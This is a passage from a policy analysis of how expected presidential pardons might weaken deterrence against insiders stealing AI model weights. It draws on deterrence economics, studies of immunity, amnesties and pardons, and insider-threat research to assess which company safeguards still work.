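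In the model of Nagin, Solow and Lum, the highest risk of apprehension that offenders will accept equals their gain, less other costs, divided by the punishment they expect if caught. The acceptable risk therefore rises as that punishment shrinks. In the example with C at zero, three in four of those found out are convicted. With no chance of a pardon, the engineer would accept up to a 27% chance of discovery. With an even chance of a pardon, the figure is 53%, and once q passes about 0.73, the engineer would act even if certain to be caught.

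People tend to give less weight to a penalty that is years away. Trade-secret prosecutions are slow, whereas an employer can dismiss someone on the day it discovers a theft, so some of the costs in C probably deter more, dollar for dollar, than a prison term does. A pardon also weakens deterrence less if it comes after the offender has endured part of the punishment. If the engineer in the first calculation, with C at zero, had to endure a fifth of the punishment before the pardon came, deterrence would fail at a q of about 0.42 instead of one third. A pre-emptive pardon spares the offender almost all of the punishment.

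All these probabilities are the insider's own estimates and may be badly wrong. The Niskanen Center's *Certainty as a foundation for justice* points out that people struggle to judge the likelihood of punishment when it is unclear, and may assume they will escape it if they believe the system will not respond. One famous pardon may therefore influence an insider more than thousands of refused applications. An economist writing for Econlib (2014) argued that Ford's pardon of Nixon made it easier for later presidents to break the law by raising their chances of escaping accountability.

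### Detection when no penalty follows

Better detection raises d, but this does little to deter an insider who would lose little if discovered. If the engineer is certain to be pardoned and C is $2 million, they would gain $2 million and lose $2 million even if the company were sure to discover the theft a month later. They would therefore be indifferent between stealing and not stealing.

The result changes if the company detects the copying in time to stop it, because the engineer then loses the gain as well. If every detection comes in time, an engineer with a 50% chance of being detected expects to gain $1 million and lose $1 million. Any higher chance of detection deters them, even though a pardon is certain. In practice the threshold would be somewhat above 50%, since a court would award less in damages for a failed theft.

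Nagin and colleagues draw the same distinction in policing. Officers can arrest someone after a crime, which does not undo it, or they can act as "sentinels" who deter crime by making it look unlikely to succeed. There is much stronger evidence that police deter crime through their presence than through arrests. At an AI company, an alarm that cuts a connection plays the same role as a sentinel.

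### Reasons to doubt a large effect

A promised pardon is unreliable. The Supreme Court held in *Connecticut Board of Pardons v. Dumschat* (1981), in a passage reproduced by the legal research site LLRX, that frequent clemency in the past does not give anyone a right to it. A president can grant a formal conditional pardon, such as one given to rebels in return for laying down their arms. The law professor Sai Prakash compares this kind of pardon to a contract in Executive Functions' *Sai Prakash on the Pardon Power*. An informal assurance of a pardon for a future theft is not binding in that way.

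Public signals about pardons are often vague or inconsistent. In April 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump was considering broad pardons for staff, the press secretary replied that the paper "should learn to take a joke". In October, Trump told an aide that she was "not going to have to worry about it", without mentioning a pardon.

An earlier hint of pardons had mixed results. *Trump's Corrupt Use of the Pardon Power* (Greenberg and Litman, 2018) recounts that Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani said in 2018 that things might get "cleaned up with some presidential pardons". Reporters were asking about Paul Manafort, who had just gone to jail, and Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer. Trump pardoned Manafort, but only after Manafort had spent almost two years in custody. He did not pardon Cohen, who cooperated with investigators, during his first term.

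Even insiders who receive a pardon may still risk prosecution. Liz Oyer, a former Justice Department pardon attorney whom the Trump administration dismissed in 2025, argues that pardoning everyone in the executive branch would put the branch beyond the reach of Congress's laws, and that such pardons might be invalid. Officials who count on them "are taking some real risks", she said, as quoted in Raw Story's *Trump's 'worried' inner circle may be in for a rude awakening* (2026). In *Buyer Beware* (Oyer, 2026), she calls it foolish to assume that the next administration would honour mass pardons. *Ex parte Garland*, which left the pardon power with few limits, would be an obstacle to her argument.

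An uncaught thief faces another difficulty as the president's term runs out, because asking for a pardon by name would reveal the crime. Only a pardon broad enough to cover unknown offences avoids this, and most employees of private companies have no reason to expect to be included in one.

These points lower q, but not necessarily by enough. An insider needs only enough chance of a pardon to make the crime seem worth the risk, not a reliable promise. In the example with C at zero, a one-in-three chance is enough. Some people will also overestimate their chances. An engineer who wrongly expects a pardon may go to prison, but the rival will still have the weights.

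Insiders with money may try to improve their odds of a pardon by hiring a broker, though no broker can guarantee one. Paid brokers advertise ties to Trump's circle when lobbying for pardons, according to CBS News' *Paid brokers tout ties to Trump's orbit to lobby for presidential pardons* (2026). In his Nobel lecture, Becker reasoned that rational thieves would spend up to the value of what they steal on carrying out the crime. The same reasoning applies to spending on escaping punishment. If the engineer could hire a broker for $1 million after a conviction, the fee would add only $300,000 to the expected cost of the theft, because the engineer would probably never have to pay it.

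An investigation burdens its target even when no conviction follows. Trump has defended pardons partly on this ground, telling Newsmax that he did not want his staff to "go through years of nonsense, hire lawyers, and everything else". Becker suggested in a footnote that the model could include arrests and trials that end without a conviction. If discovery always led to $500,000 in legal bills, and C were $2 million, the threshold for q would rise from 0.6 to two thirds. An early pardon could remove much of this modest improvement by ending the federal case before the bills mounted up.

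Moral restraint is probably a stronger reason for doubt. Many engineers would not sell their employer's secrets at any price, so q does not affect their decision. Becker's full model allows for this through a variable that includes a person's willingness to commit an illegal act. But a company needs everyone with access to hold back, because one stolen copy of the weights is enough to do the damage.

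Pardons might also weaken respect for the law. Beccaria called clemency a "tacit disapprobation of the laws", meaning that a ruler who pardons an offence implies that the law against it is wrong or too harsh. An insider who already believes that taking government records serves a good cause may see a pardon for similar conduct as official agreement. The formula does not include this effect, which would make the insider more willing to act even if their estimate of q stayed the same.

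### Who takes the job, and who works beside them

Political protection may also change who wants the job, whereas the calculation so far takes the workforce as given. In the example with C at $2 million, theft has an expected profit of $1.2 million for someone certain of a pardon and an expected loss of $1.8 million for someone with no chance of one. A protected person who wants to exploit the access would therefore value the job more than an honest applicant does, and might accept lower pay or lobby harder to get it. Surveys of existing staff would not detect this risk, because the people who pose it may not have been hired yet.

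How much this selection matters depends on who does the hiring. An AI company can choose among applicants, few of whom will be close to the president. In government, the officials who appoint an insider may be close to the president who could pardon that insider. Bowman (2021), in *Presidential Pardons and the Problem of Impunity*, examines the possibility that presidents will use pardons to protect relatives and political or business associates, who are also likely to benefit from such appointments.

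Protection seldom covers everyone involved, however. The press report that Radcliffe relayed in October described a blanket pardon for all junior White House staff as unlikely. A colleague without protection still faces the full expected penalty, and so has good reason to report the theft or refuse to help. If the engineer needed approval from a second person who faced the same risks with no hope of a pardon, that person's expected loss would be $3.8 million. The engineer could not cover that loss from a copy worth $2 million. If a pardon were certain for both, each would expect to lose only $800,000, and the copy would be worth more than their combined expected loss of $1.6 million.

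## What people do when a penalty is removed

Researchers cannot exempt engineers from prosecution to test whether more of them steal, so they have studied diplomats, taxpayers and prisoners whose punishment changed for reasons outside their control. Most of these studies support the prediction that people offend more when they expect less punishment. But the size of the effect varies widely, and most of the offences were small or repeated, unlike the theft of a model's weights.

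### Diplomats' parking in New York

Until late 2002, diplomats at United Nations missions in New York could ignore parking tickets because immunity protected them from any penalty. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied the city's records from November 1997 to the end of 2002 for 149 countries, whose missions had about 1,700 diplomats at the start of that period. The diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which typically meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance.

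In October 2002, the State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic plates from any car with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The average country had 978 in the five years before the change and 11 in the three years after it.

| Country | Unpaid violations per diplomat per year, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
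| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Germany | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The new rule applied to every mission at once, so there was no comparison group of diplomats who kept their immunity. But the fall was so large and sudden that it is hard to think of another cause. Some drivers may have kept parking illegally and started paying their tickets, but this cannot explain much of the fall, because Fisman and Miguel's estimate still implied a drop of more than 96% when they counted paid tickets as well.

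Before 2002, many diplomats in New York obeyed the parking rules even though they faced no legal penalty for breaking them. Diplomats from 22 countries, including Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan, averaged zero unpaid tickets when rounded to the nearest tenth, although a few missions, such as Turkey's, parked illegally and paid the fines. A model based only on expected penalties would predict widespread illegal parking by diplomats from every country. Fisman and Miguel attribute the differences between countries to norms that diplomats brought from home. They estimate that a country with as little corruption as Norway would have about 80% fewer violations than one with as much as Nigeria. There was little sign that informal punishment at home restrained diplomats. A search of 504 European news outlets found only 25 stories about the parking violations, and diplomats who broke the rules early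 in their posting did not leave New York any sooner.

Good norms weakened somewhat with time. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed, and the proportional rise was largest among those from the least corrupt countries, who committed very few at first. The paper reports an average rise of 8.4% for each extra month. That looks too high, because the regression uses the logarithm of time, and its coefficient implies a rise of about 6% each time the length of stay doubles. Even the smaller figure suggests that some people break a rule, find that nothing happens and keep breaking it.

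This is also some of the clearest evidence on official immunity and corruption, because officials from every country had the same immunity on the same streets in New York. Comparisons of countries by the immunity they give their own politicians are harder to interpret, since a country that tolerates corruption may both protect its politicians and enforce its laws weakly.

### Tax amnesties and the hope of another

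A tax amnesty lets people who have evaded tax pay some or all of what they owe without facing prosecution or penalties. Like a pardon, it forgives a past offence, and taxpayers who have seen one amnesty may reasonably expect another.

In laboratory tax experiments, participants usually receive money, decide how much of it to report and risk an audit and a fine. In *Amazing Grace*, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) found that compliance was higher after an amnesty combined with tougher enforcement than after tougher enforcement alone. Forgiveness therefore does not necessarily make people less honest. One possible reason is that someone who has hidden income for years may fear that an honest return will raise questions about the earlier ones, and an amnesty removes that fear.

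This result is only mildly reassuring about pardons. A president who pardons a thief does not usually announce stricter enforcement at the same time, and participants in a laboratory experiment do not risk prison. The comparison also concerns behaviour after an amnesty, whereas an insider who hopes for a pardon is acting before one.

Economists have mainly used models to study how people behave when they expect a tax amnesty. In Malik and Schwab's model, in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties*, people do not know when they file how much evasion will trouble them, and an amnesty lets them correct the return later. They initially report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely. Alm and Beck (1990), in *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues*, concluded that compliance can improve if people expect a future amnesty to bring tougher enforcement than they face now, but can fall if they expect another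 lax one. A pardon with no conditions is much closer to a lax amnesty.

Field evidence is harder to interpret, because an amnesty changes several things at once. People learn about the penalties and come to expect another amnesty, and their sense of duty may change. *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties* describes a field experiment run with the Dominican Republic and starts from the premise that much remains unknown about how well amnesties work, for whom and why. The models' prediction should not be treated as a measured effect.

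### Italy's conditional pardon

In July 2006, Italy's parliament took three years off the sentences of most prisoners to relieve overcrowding. The prison population fell from 60,710 to 38,847 overnight. Under the law, anyone who committed another crime within five years and received a new sentence of more than two years for it would also have to serve the time the pardon had suspended.

*The Deterrent Effects of Prison* (Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, 2009) used this condition to measure deterrence. Two people with identical sentences could have different amounts of time suspended because one had entered prison earlier. Over seven months, 11.5% of the 20,950 people in the comparison returned to prison on a new charge. Each extra month of suspended sentence reduced the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points, or about 1.3% of the average rate. Among people with the same original sentence,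 12.9% of those with less time suspended returned, compared with 10.2% of those with more.

Someone with an extra month suspended had also served a month less, so the estimate combines two effects. Research on prisoners in the US state of Georgia found that serving longer reduced reoffending. If that was also true in Italy, the threat alone deterred people more than the estimate suggests. However, seven months is a short period, and people with original sentences above 69 months hardly responded.

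The condition matters because it lengthens the sentence a person risks for the next crime. In an example from Drago and colleagues, two people consider a robbery that carries up to ten years. One has a one-year suspended sentence and risks eleven years, while the other has a two-year suspended sentence and risks twelve. Under an unconditional pardon, both would risk ten, the same as anyone else. Such a pardon adds no deterrence, and it reduces deterrence if it leads people to expect another pardon.

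Attaching a condition to a pardon would do little to protect model weights, however. The condition restrains people only after they are pardoned, when a first theft has already done the damage. A pre-emptive pardon has no sentence to suspend, although a president could attach other conditions to it. A president who wanted to protect a repeat offender could also pardon the second crime.

Italian legislators also took care not to reward crimes committed in anticipation of the pardon. It covered only offences before May 2, 2006, and they announced that date as soon as the debate began. An early version of *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration* explains that if offenders can see a collective pardon coming, the best time to commit a crime is just before it. A US president who issues a broad pardon on the last day of a term, covering everything up to that day, gives the same opportunity to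 insiders who know it is coming.

There is indirect evidence that Italian offenders did think ahead. Barbarino and Mastrobuoni (2012), in *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration*, examined eight collective pardons between 1962 and 1995. Monthly national figures implied that a 10% fall in the number of prisoners raised crime by about 1.5%. Yearly regional figures, which let the economists remove changes in expectations shared by the whole country, implied about 3.5%. They interpret the gap as deterrence: just after a pardon, offenders know that another is unlikely soon and that a new conviction may revive their old sentence. Because there were no monthly data on prisoners, the monthly figure is approximate and the gap is weak evidence of how much expectations matter.

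Crime also rose after the 2006 release, but this does not show that the pardon had weakened deterrence. Buonanno and Raphael (2013), in *Incarceration and Incapacitation*, tested for a break in national crime rates at the time of the release and attributed a substantial effect to incapacitation, which is the prevention of crime outside prison by keeping people inside it. This effect does not apply to an engineer who has never been to prison.

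The pardon also hurt the government politically. Drago, Galbiati and Sobbrio (2017), in *Voters' Response to Public Policies*, found more reoffending in municipalities where pardoned residents had shorter suspended sentences to deter them. Newspapers there were more likely to report crimes by pardoned people, and voters had a lower opinion of the government's ability to control crime. A president in a final term has less reason to worry about such a reaction.

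### Shorter sentences in France

France's president granted a collective pardon on Bastille Day, July 14, 1996. The number of weeks taken off each sentence depended on the prisoner's expected release date, and it jumped sharply at one date. In *Sentence Reductions and Recidivism*, Maurin and Ouss compared prisoners on either side of that date and found a matching jump in reoffending. Drago and colleagues cite the result as further evidence that people who serve less time reoffend more.

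That finding is about leaving prison early, which is different from expecting never to go. A shorter stay may leave less time for rehabilitation, make prison seem less frightening, or lead people to expect shortened sentences. The comparison cannot separate these explanations. A doctoral thesis, *Prison, reentry and recidivism* (2016), re-examined the same pardon, taking prisoners' expectations into account. Its results suggest that the effect of a sentence reduction depends on its design, so it would be unwise to apply one estimate to every kind of clemency. It also found that fast-track procedures, which send people to prison sooner, greatly reduced later reoffending. This fits the theory that delay weakens a penalty.

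People can respond to a changed penalty only if they know about it. In *Learning by doing*, Philippe studied a French reform that drastically increased sentences for one type of repeat offence. Publicity had no effect on behaviour in the short run. People with direct experience of the reform later committed fewer of the targeted crimes, as did their co-defendants, but their other criminal peers did not. Ordinary offenders may therefore be slow to notice a change in pardon policy. But presidential pardons get far more coverage than most sentencing reforms, and a political appointee is unlikely to miss them.

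### Clemency and weaker enforcement in the United States

Clemency is hard to study in the United States because pardons are rare and release few people. Barbarino and Mastrobuoni cite a study of governors who spared prisoners on death row, in which Mocan and Gittings (2001) found that three additional pardons were associated with 1 to 1.5 additional homicides. This is a direct estimate of clemency's effect on other people's crimes, but it concerns murder and the death penalty, and researchers disagree sharply about whether the death penalty deters anyone.

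Individual cases are easier to find than measured effects. In January 2021, Trump commuted the 24-year sentence of Eliyahu Weinstein, a New Jersey fraudster. In 2025 a federal jury convicted Weinstein of a new investment fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 37 years. In 2016, Obama commuted the life sentence of Carol Denise Richardson, a drug offender. She returned to prison the next year after a theft that broke the terms of her supervised release. Neither case shows that clemency caused the new crime, because some people also reoffend after serving their full sentence. In a 1978 Italian study led by the judge Girolamo Tartaglione, 31.2% of pardoned prisoners reoffended, compared with 32.9% of those who had finished their terms (summarised by Barbarino and Mastrobuoni).

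Recent changes in white-collar enforcement are also difficult to evaluate because the number of prosecutions depends on enforcement as well as on how much crime occurs. In February 2025, Trump ordered a pause in new cases under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials, and the Justice Department issued narrower enforcement guidelines that June. Prosecutions could fall after such a change whether companies were paying more bribes, fewer or the same number. Bribery often takes years to come to light, and investigators who stop looking will find less of it. New York's parking records avoided this problem because the city kept writing tickets even when it could not enforce them. An AI company that keeps complete access logs could likewise count violations whether or not anyone prosecutes them.

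### What applies to a skilled employee

Diplomats are the closest match to AI engineers in education and social standing. Missions choose them partly for their schooling and language skills, and they have careers to protect. Their response to losing their plates suggests that respectable professionals notice even modest penalties. The Italian prisoners are a much worse match. Fewer than 1% had a college degree, about a third had held a permanent job, and most had committed drug or property offences. Drago and colleagues doubt whether their results extend to people who have never been in prison.

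The 98% figure does not apply to theft of model weights. It measures how often diplomats committed a petty offence that was a habit for many of them, whereas most engineers will never steal anything. Diplomats also knew they were immune, and nobody seems to have punished them at home. An engineer can only hope for a pardon and would probably still lose their job.

The gradual erosion of norms is more relevant. A diplomat could learn from dozens of small violations that nothing would happen, while someone who steals a model's weights may need to do it only once. But employees can test smaller rules first, for instance by sending a file to a personal account or borrowing a colleague's password. If nobody reacts, they may conclude that a larger violation is safe too. A company can counter that impression without a prosecutor by responding quickly to minor breaches.

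A small change in behaviour could still matter a lot, and studies like these would struggle to detect it. Suppose each of the 50 people RAND would allow to work directly with the weights had a one in 1,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The company would face about a 5% chance of at least one theft that year. If the hope of a pardon doubled each person's chance, the company's risk would rise to about 9.5%. To detect such a doubling reliably, a researcher would have to follow more than 20,000 people with a hope of a pardon and as many without one for a year, far more people than have this kind of access.

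## Studies of insider theft and of employees' fear of punishment

Two bodies of research are more relevant to AI engineers than the studies of diplomats and prisoners. Some researchers reconstruct real thefts and betrayals from court files and press reports to learn when and why insiders act, and who noticed beforehand. Others ask ordinary employees whether they would break security rules and what they think would happen if they did. Neither group normally considers political protection, so there is almost no research on whether insiders steal more when they expect a pardon. The research is more useful for identifying which safeguards still work when the threat of prosecution does not deter insiders.

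### Theft around resignation

Few known data breaches involve deliberate misuse of access. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which uses records from police forces, forensic firms and other contributors, covers 12,195 confirmed breaches in the year to October 2024. About 6% involved privilege misuse, mostly by employees. The real share may be higher, because an employee who copies files with a valid password is harder to notice than a gang that encrypts them and demands a ransom.

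CERT, a security research programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected insider cases since 2001. It had more than 700 when *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure* was published in The CERT Guide to Insider Threats, and a US court had found the insider guilty in every one. CERT's Dawn Cappelli told Silicon UK that people who steal intellectual property are typically scientists, programmers and engineers who take what they have been working on, though about 29% were salespeople with customer information. They usually steal it at work, during normal hours, using access their employer gave them.

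Many insiders who steal data do so shortly before they leave. In 48 CERT cases, over half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of their departure. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) tried to work out how far back a company should look when someone resigns. They began with 93 thefts, but only 26 had the right sequence of events and exact enough dates. They fitted a curve to the number of days between each insider's last theft and departure, then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of cases.

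| Period reviewed before departure | Share of last thefts a review could find |
|---|---|
| Three weeks | Slightly more than 30% |
| 60 days | About 70% |
| More than about 130 days | Little gain from each extra day |

These figures are rough. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the curve fitted the 26 cases poorly, and they knew of no organisation that had tried the method. They also counted only the last theft, so the method would count as successful against an engineer who had been copying files for two years if the final copy fell within the review period. They chose cases in which the insider left before anyone discovered the theft, so the sample cannot show how many insiders steal and stay.

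A departure check does not depend on prosecution. The company keeps its logs for at least the review period, has someone read them closely when an employee gives notice, and can then block a transfer or confront the employee at the exit interview. But this protects the company only if most of the harm comes after the employee leaves. Moore and colleagues assume that it does, which is reasonable for a chemist who takes a formula to a new job but much less so for an engineer who copies a model's weights and sends them to a buyer the same night. For weights, the check is a useful addition to egress limits but cannot replace them.

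Insiders with political protection may also time their thefts differently. Everyone in the CERT files ran at least some risk of prosecution, and some may have waited until they were about to leave because discovery would matter less by then. Someone who does not fear discovery has less reason to wait.

### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers describe a path by which an employee becomes dangerous over time. Their article, *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, appeared in 2015 in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*. The path starts with personal predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules, a drinking problem or contacts with a rival group. Stress at work or at home then makes these worse, and the employee starts to behave in ways that worry other people. The organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it badly, and the employee attacks. Help or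 a sensible response from the organisation can take the person off the path at any point.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from a 2010 analysis of insider cases. Of the insiders who gave protected information to a foreign government, 92% had previously had a bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review. About 80% of offenders had already come to their organisation's attention for lateness, arguments, security violations or similar behaviour.

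Such figures make insiders look easier to spot than they are because they leave out loyal employees, many of whom have also had a poor review. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is planning a theft, and that 80% of thieves show warning signs but only 5% of honest staff do. A company with 1,000 employees would then flag about 50 honest people and at most one thief. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever attack, and that nobody has firmly established a way to predict who will. Their method is therefore a better basis for talking to an employee than for accusing one.

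Fear of punishment is not an element of the path, but it may still matter. Nearly all the offenders risked prison, so comparing their lives could not show what would have happened without that risk.

### Why Americans have spied, and how the authorities caught them

Spies are a useful comparison because, like many AI engineers, they had access to information that a foreign government wanted. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, examined 209 people who committed espionage-related offences. The table gives the share of each group for whom each motive was the only or main one.

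| Only or main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills or recognition | 1% | 2% | 1% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. Herbig assigned motives from published sources rather than interviews, and warns that ranking them is subjective. In the latest group, 45 of the 67 people had more than one motive.

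The mix of motives affects how much a pardon could matter. Someone who sells secrets for money has reason to weigh the payment against a prison term, as in Becker's model. However, among spies in the latest group whose payment is known, 68% received nothing, often because the authorities stopped them before they were paid. A person who acts for a cause may accept the risk of prison anyway, but is also more likely than most to expect a pardon if the president shares that cause.

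The record of how the authorities caught these people is more worrying. Since 1990, surveillance has made up 36% of the known detection methods, tips 22%, confessions and telephone taps 9% each, and offers to sell information 7%. The figures are incomplete because investigators conceal their methods. Still, a company cannot legally tap an employee's home telephone or follow a suspect abroad. If officials protect an insider by refusing to investigate, the company loses some of the methods that have worked best against spies and has to make up for them with its own logs and staff.

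Sentences have become shorter. In the latest group, 42% received less than five years in prison, compared with 12% of those who began before 1980. It is hard to tell from these figures whether shorter sentences affected the amount of spying, because the latest group includes more people convicted of leaks and export violations, and different laws cover those offences. The number of known spies also depends on how hard the government looks for them.

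Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who sold secrets to Moscow, believed he could "get away with it", according to a 2003 Justice Department report quoted in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014). The report also mentions money, low self-esteem and a fascination with spying. Hanssen searched the FBI's internal database for his own name to check whether anyone was investigating him. His confidence came from a low chance of discovery, and he had no reason to expect a pardon. The case supports the idea that a low expected penalty encourages insiders, but it cannot separate that effect from his other motives.

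### Asking employees about punishment

Unlike case files, surveys include people who have never stolen anything. An early survey, Detmar Straub's *Effective IS Security* (1990), covered 1,211 organisations. Those that used deterrent procedures and preventive security software reported less computer abuse. However, organisations can report only the abuse they discover, and those that take security seriously probably differ from others in many ways.

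Later researchers questioned employees directly, often by describing an imaginary worker who breaks a rule and asking whether the respondent would do the same. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009), in *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies. People who expected severe penalties were less willing to misuse systems, and severity mattered more than certainty, the reverse of Beccaria's principle. The effect of expected penalties varied with the respondent's moral standards.

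Siponen and Vance, in *Neutralization* (2010), studied the excuses people give themselves for breaking rules, an idea from criminology. An employee may think that nobody will be hurt, that the work could not be done otherwise, or that loyalty to colleagues matters more than the rule. Willingness to accept such excuses strongly predicted whether employees said they would break a security rule. Once the statistical model included these excuses, formal penalties no longer had a significant effect. A pardon for similar conduct might supply another excuse, though they did not test that.

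Surveys often contradict one another, so researchers have pooled them. Trang and Brendel (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research*, combined 35 studies with 10,547 observations. For both formal penalties and informal ones, such as losing a manager's respect, employees who thought penalties were more severe or more certain were more likely to follow the rules. Employees who expected quick penalties were also more likely to comply. Formal and informal penalties had similar effects.

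In this research, "formal" penalties are ones the employer enforces, such as a reprimand or dismissal. The results are therefore better evidence about the consequences that remain after a pardon than about legal deterrence. If informal penalties work about as well as formal ones, coworkers' disapproval still deters theft in a company whose staff despise it, even when prosecutors do nothing. This deterrent would be weaker in a team that admired the thief's cause.

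Norms and attitudes seem to matter more than penalties, though penalties have a moderate link with compliance. In *Seeing the forest and the trees*, Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy pooled 25 studies and found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs were important, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. They later extended the analysis to 95 papers under the same title. The correlations for the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment were both between 0.30 and 0.50, which researchers usually call medium. Correlations in that range mean that each factor accounts for between 9% and 25% of the variation in compliance.

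These findings do not prove that expecting punishment makes people follow the rules. Conscientious employees may pay more attention to the rules and so know more about the penalties. Trang and Brendel used only correlations and left out effects measured in experiments that varied the threatened penalty. Some of the studies they cite found that people who expected more punishment complied less.

The surveys also mostly cover small offences, such as leaving a computer unlocked or using the internet for personal reasons. Trang and Brendel found that penalties predicted behaviour better when the breach was malicious, which suggests that fear of punishment may matter more for theft than for carelessness. But only one entry in their database counted as fully malicious, so they had to combine it with partly malicious breaches such as unauthorised access. The result is therefore not a reliable estimate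 for people who steal model weights.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) argue that security researchers should directly examine the basic assumptions of deterrence theory. One relevant assumption is that the people with the power to punish an offender want to do so. The surveys ask employees how likely and how severe a penalty would be, but not whether a powerful friend could cancel it.

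Researchers could test this fairly cheaply. They could describe an engineer who has the chance to copy a confidential model, tell half of the respondents that the president recently pardoned someone for a similar theft, and compare the answers. A second version could say that the engineer has friends in the White House. The answers would still show only what people say they would do, and few people will admit to a stranger that they might commit a serious crime. It would be easier to learn whether respondents would report the engineer, because honest employees have less reason to hide their answer.

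### What vetting can and cannot do

The evidence on how well vetting works comes mostly from cases where it failed. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie-detector tests. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant where he had long been a trusted employee. Bunn and Sagan use such cases to warn managers of nuclear sites against relying on background checks, since many thieves became criminals only after they were hired. Because these cases don't show how many thieves the checks kept out, they justify adding other controls but not dropping the checks.

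Vetting also relies on the legal system. Aaron Alexis, a contractor who shot dead twelve people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, had a history of arrests and psychiatric problems. According to Shaw and Sellers, neither his employer nor the body responsible for his clearance saw the police records, because he had never been convicted. If prosecutors drop cases against people with political protection, later employers will find fewer convictions when they vet applicants. An AI company can partly compensate by asking previous employers about dismissals and security breaches, though many of them will confirm only dates of employment.

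Even an honest employee may give in to threats. In 2004, robbers stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. The robbers held both men's families hostage and forced the men to carry out the theft. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Two-party authorisation can fail if both people are coerced, as in this robbery, or if they collude. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which about 10% of the crimes involved several insiders working together. Guards, whom managers also tend to trust, committed 41% of the insider thefts in a collection of cases from guarded non-nuclear sites.

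### Reports from colleagues

Colleagues often know that something is wrong. In a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% had worried a supervisor or co-worker before the attack, according to Bunn and Sagan. Knowledge of a plan is much more useful than vague worry, but it is rarer. Shaw and Sellers cite research on attacks at banks and other financial companies, which found that somebody else had specific information about the insider's plans in 31% of attacks. Co-workers were among those who knew in 64% of these cases, or about one in five of all the attacks.

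Many people who notice a colleague's suspicious behaviour do not report it. Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008, and told fellow union members to look out "if a holy war comes". The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of them did. Authorities in Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda.

Managers can be just as reluctant. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, openly defended suicide bombers for years before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. Removing him would have required a long and awkward procedure, and his superiors knew he would soon move to another base. Some also feared disciplining a Muslim officer for his political statements would look discriminatory. His formal reviews stayed positive, so an FBI-led team that checked them saw no reason to investigate further.

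According to Shaw and Sellers, co-workers stay silent because they do not want to ruin someone's career, fear retribution, or believe that management favours the person. Political protection probably strengthens the last two reasons. Peer reporting can work without prosecution, but only if staff believe that the company will act on a report and protect the person who made it. A company could authorise its security team to suspend anyone's access while it looks into a report, whatever the person's connections.

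Senior people can undo security measures by making exceptions. In 1984, after the Indian government attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outside of her compound. She refused because she thought the change would damage her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards killed her that October. Judging people by their religion would be wrong, and illegal in most workplaces. Bunn and Sagan draw the narrower lesson that leaders should not overrule security staff solely for personal or political reasons.

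### Grievances and dismissals

Handling complaints well is one of the few measures that make an attack less attractive without threatening anyone. In the sabotage study, 92% of the attacks followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute with the employer. Bunn and Sagan say that employers can reduce resentment without great difficulty or expense by dealing with complaints, thanking people for good work and restraining bullying managers.

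The evidence is weaker for theft. Bunn and Sagan note that nobody knows how much resentment adds to the risk of the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material. Disgruntlement was the only or main motive for just 15% of the spies in Herbig's latest group. Fair treatment will do little to stop someone who wants money or who took the job to steal. It is worth doing because it costs little and has other benefits, but a company should not count on it to protect model weights.

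Dismissal needs particular care because it is the main penalty an employer controls and it can provoke an attack. Shaw and Sellers report that dismissed employees carried out more than 80% of sabotage attacks on critical information systems. They describe a chief information officer who lost his job for spying on executives' messages and hacked the company several years later. He said his motive was the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him.

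An AI company that cannot count on prosecutors will have to rely more on dismissal, so it should end an employee's access to weights and sensitive data before telling them they are dismissed. Resignations are harder to handle, because the employee chooses the date and may have already copied the files. The company can still withdraw access to the weights on the day it receives notice, let the employee finish other work, and use the remaining weeks to review the logs.

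## Recent cases: Social Security records and AI company employees

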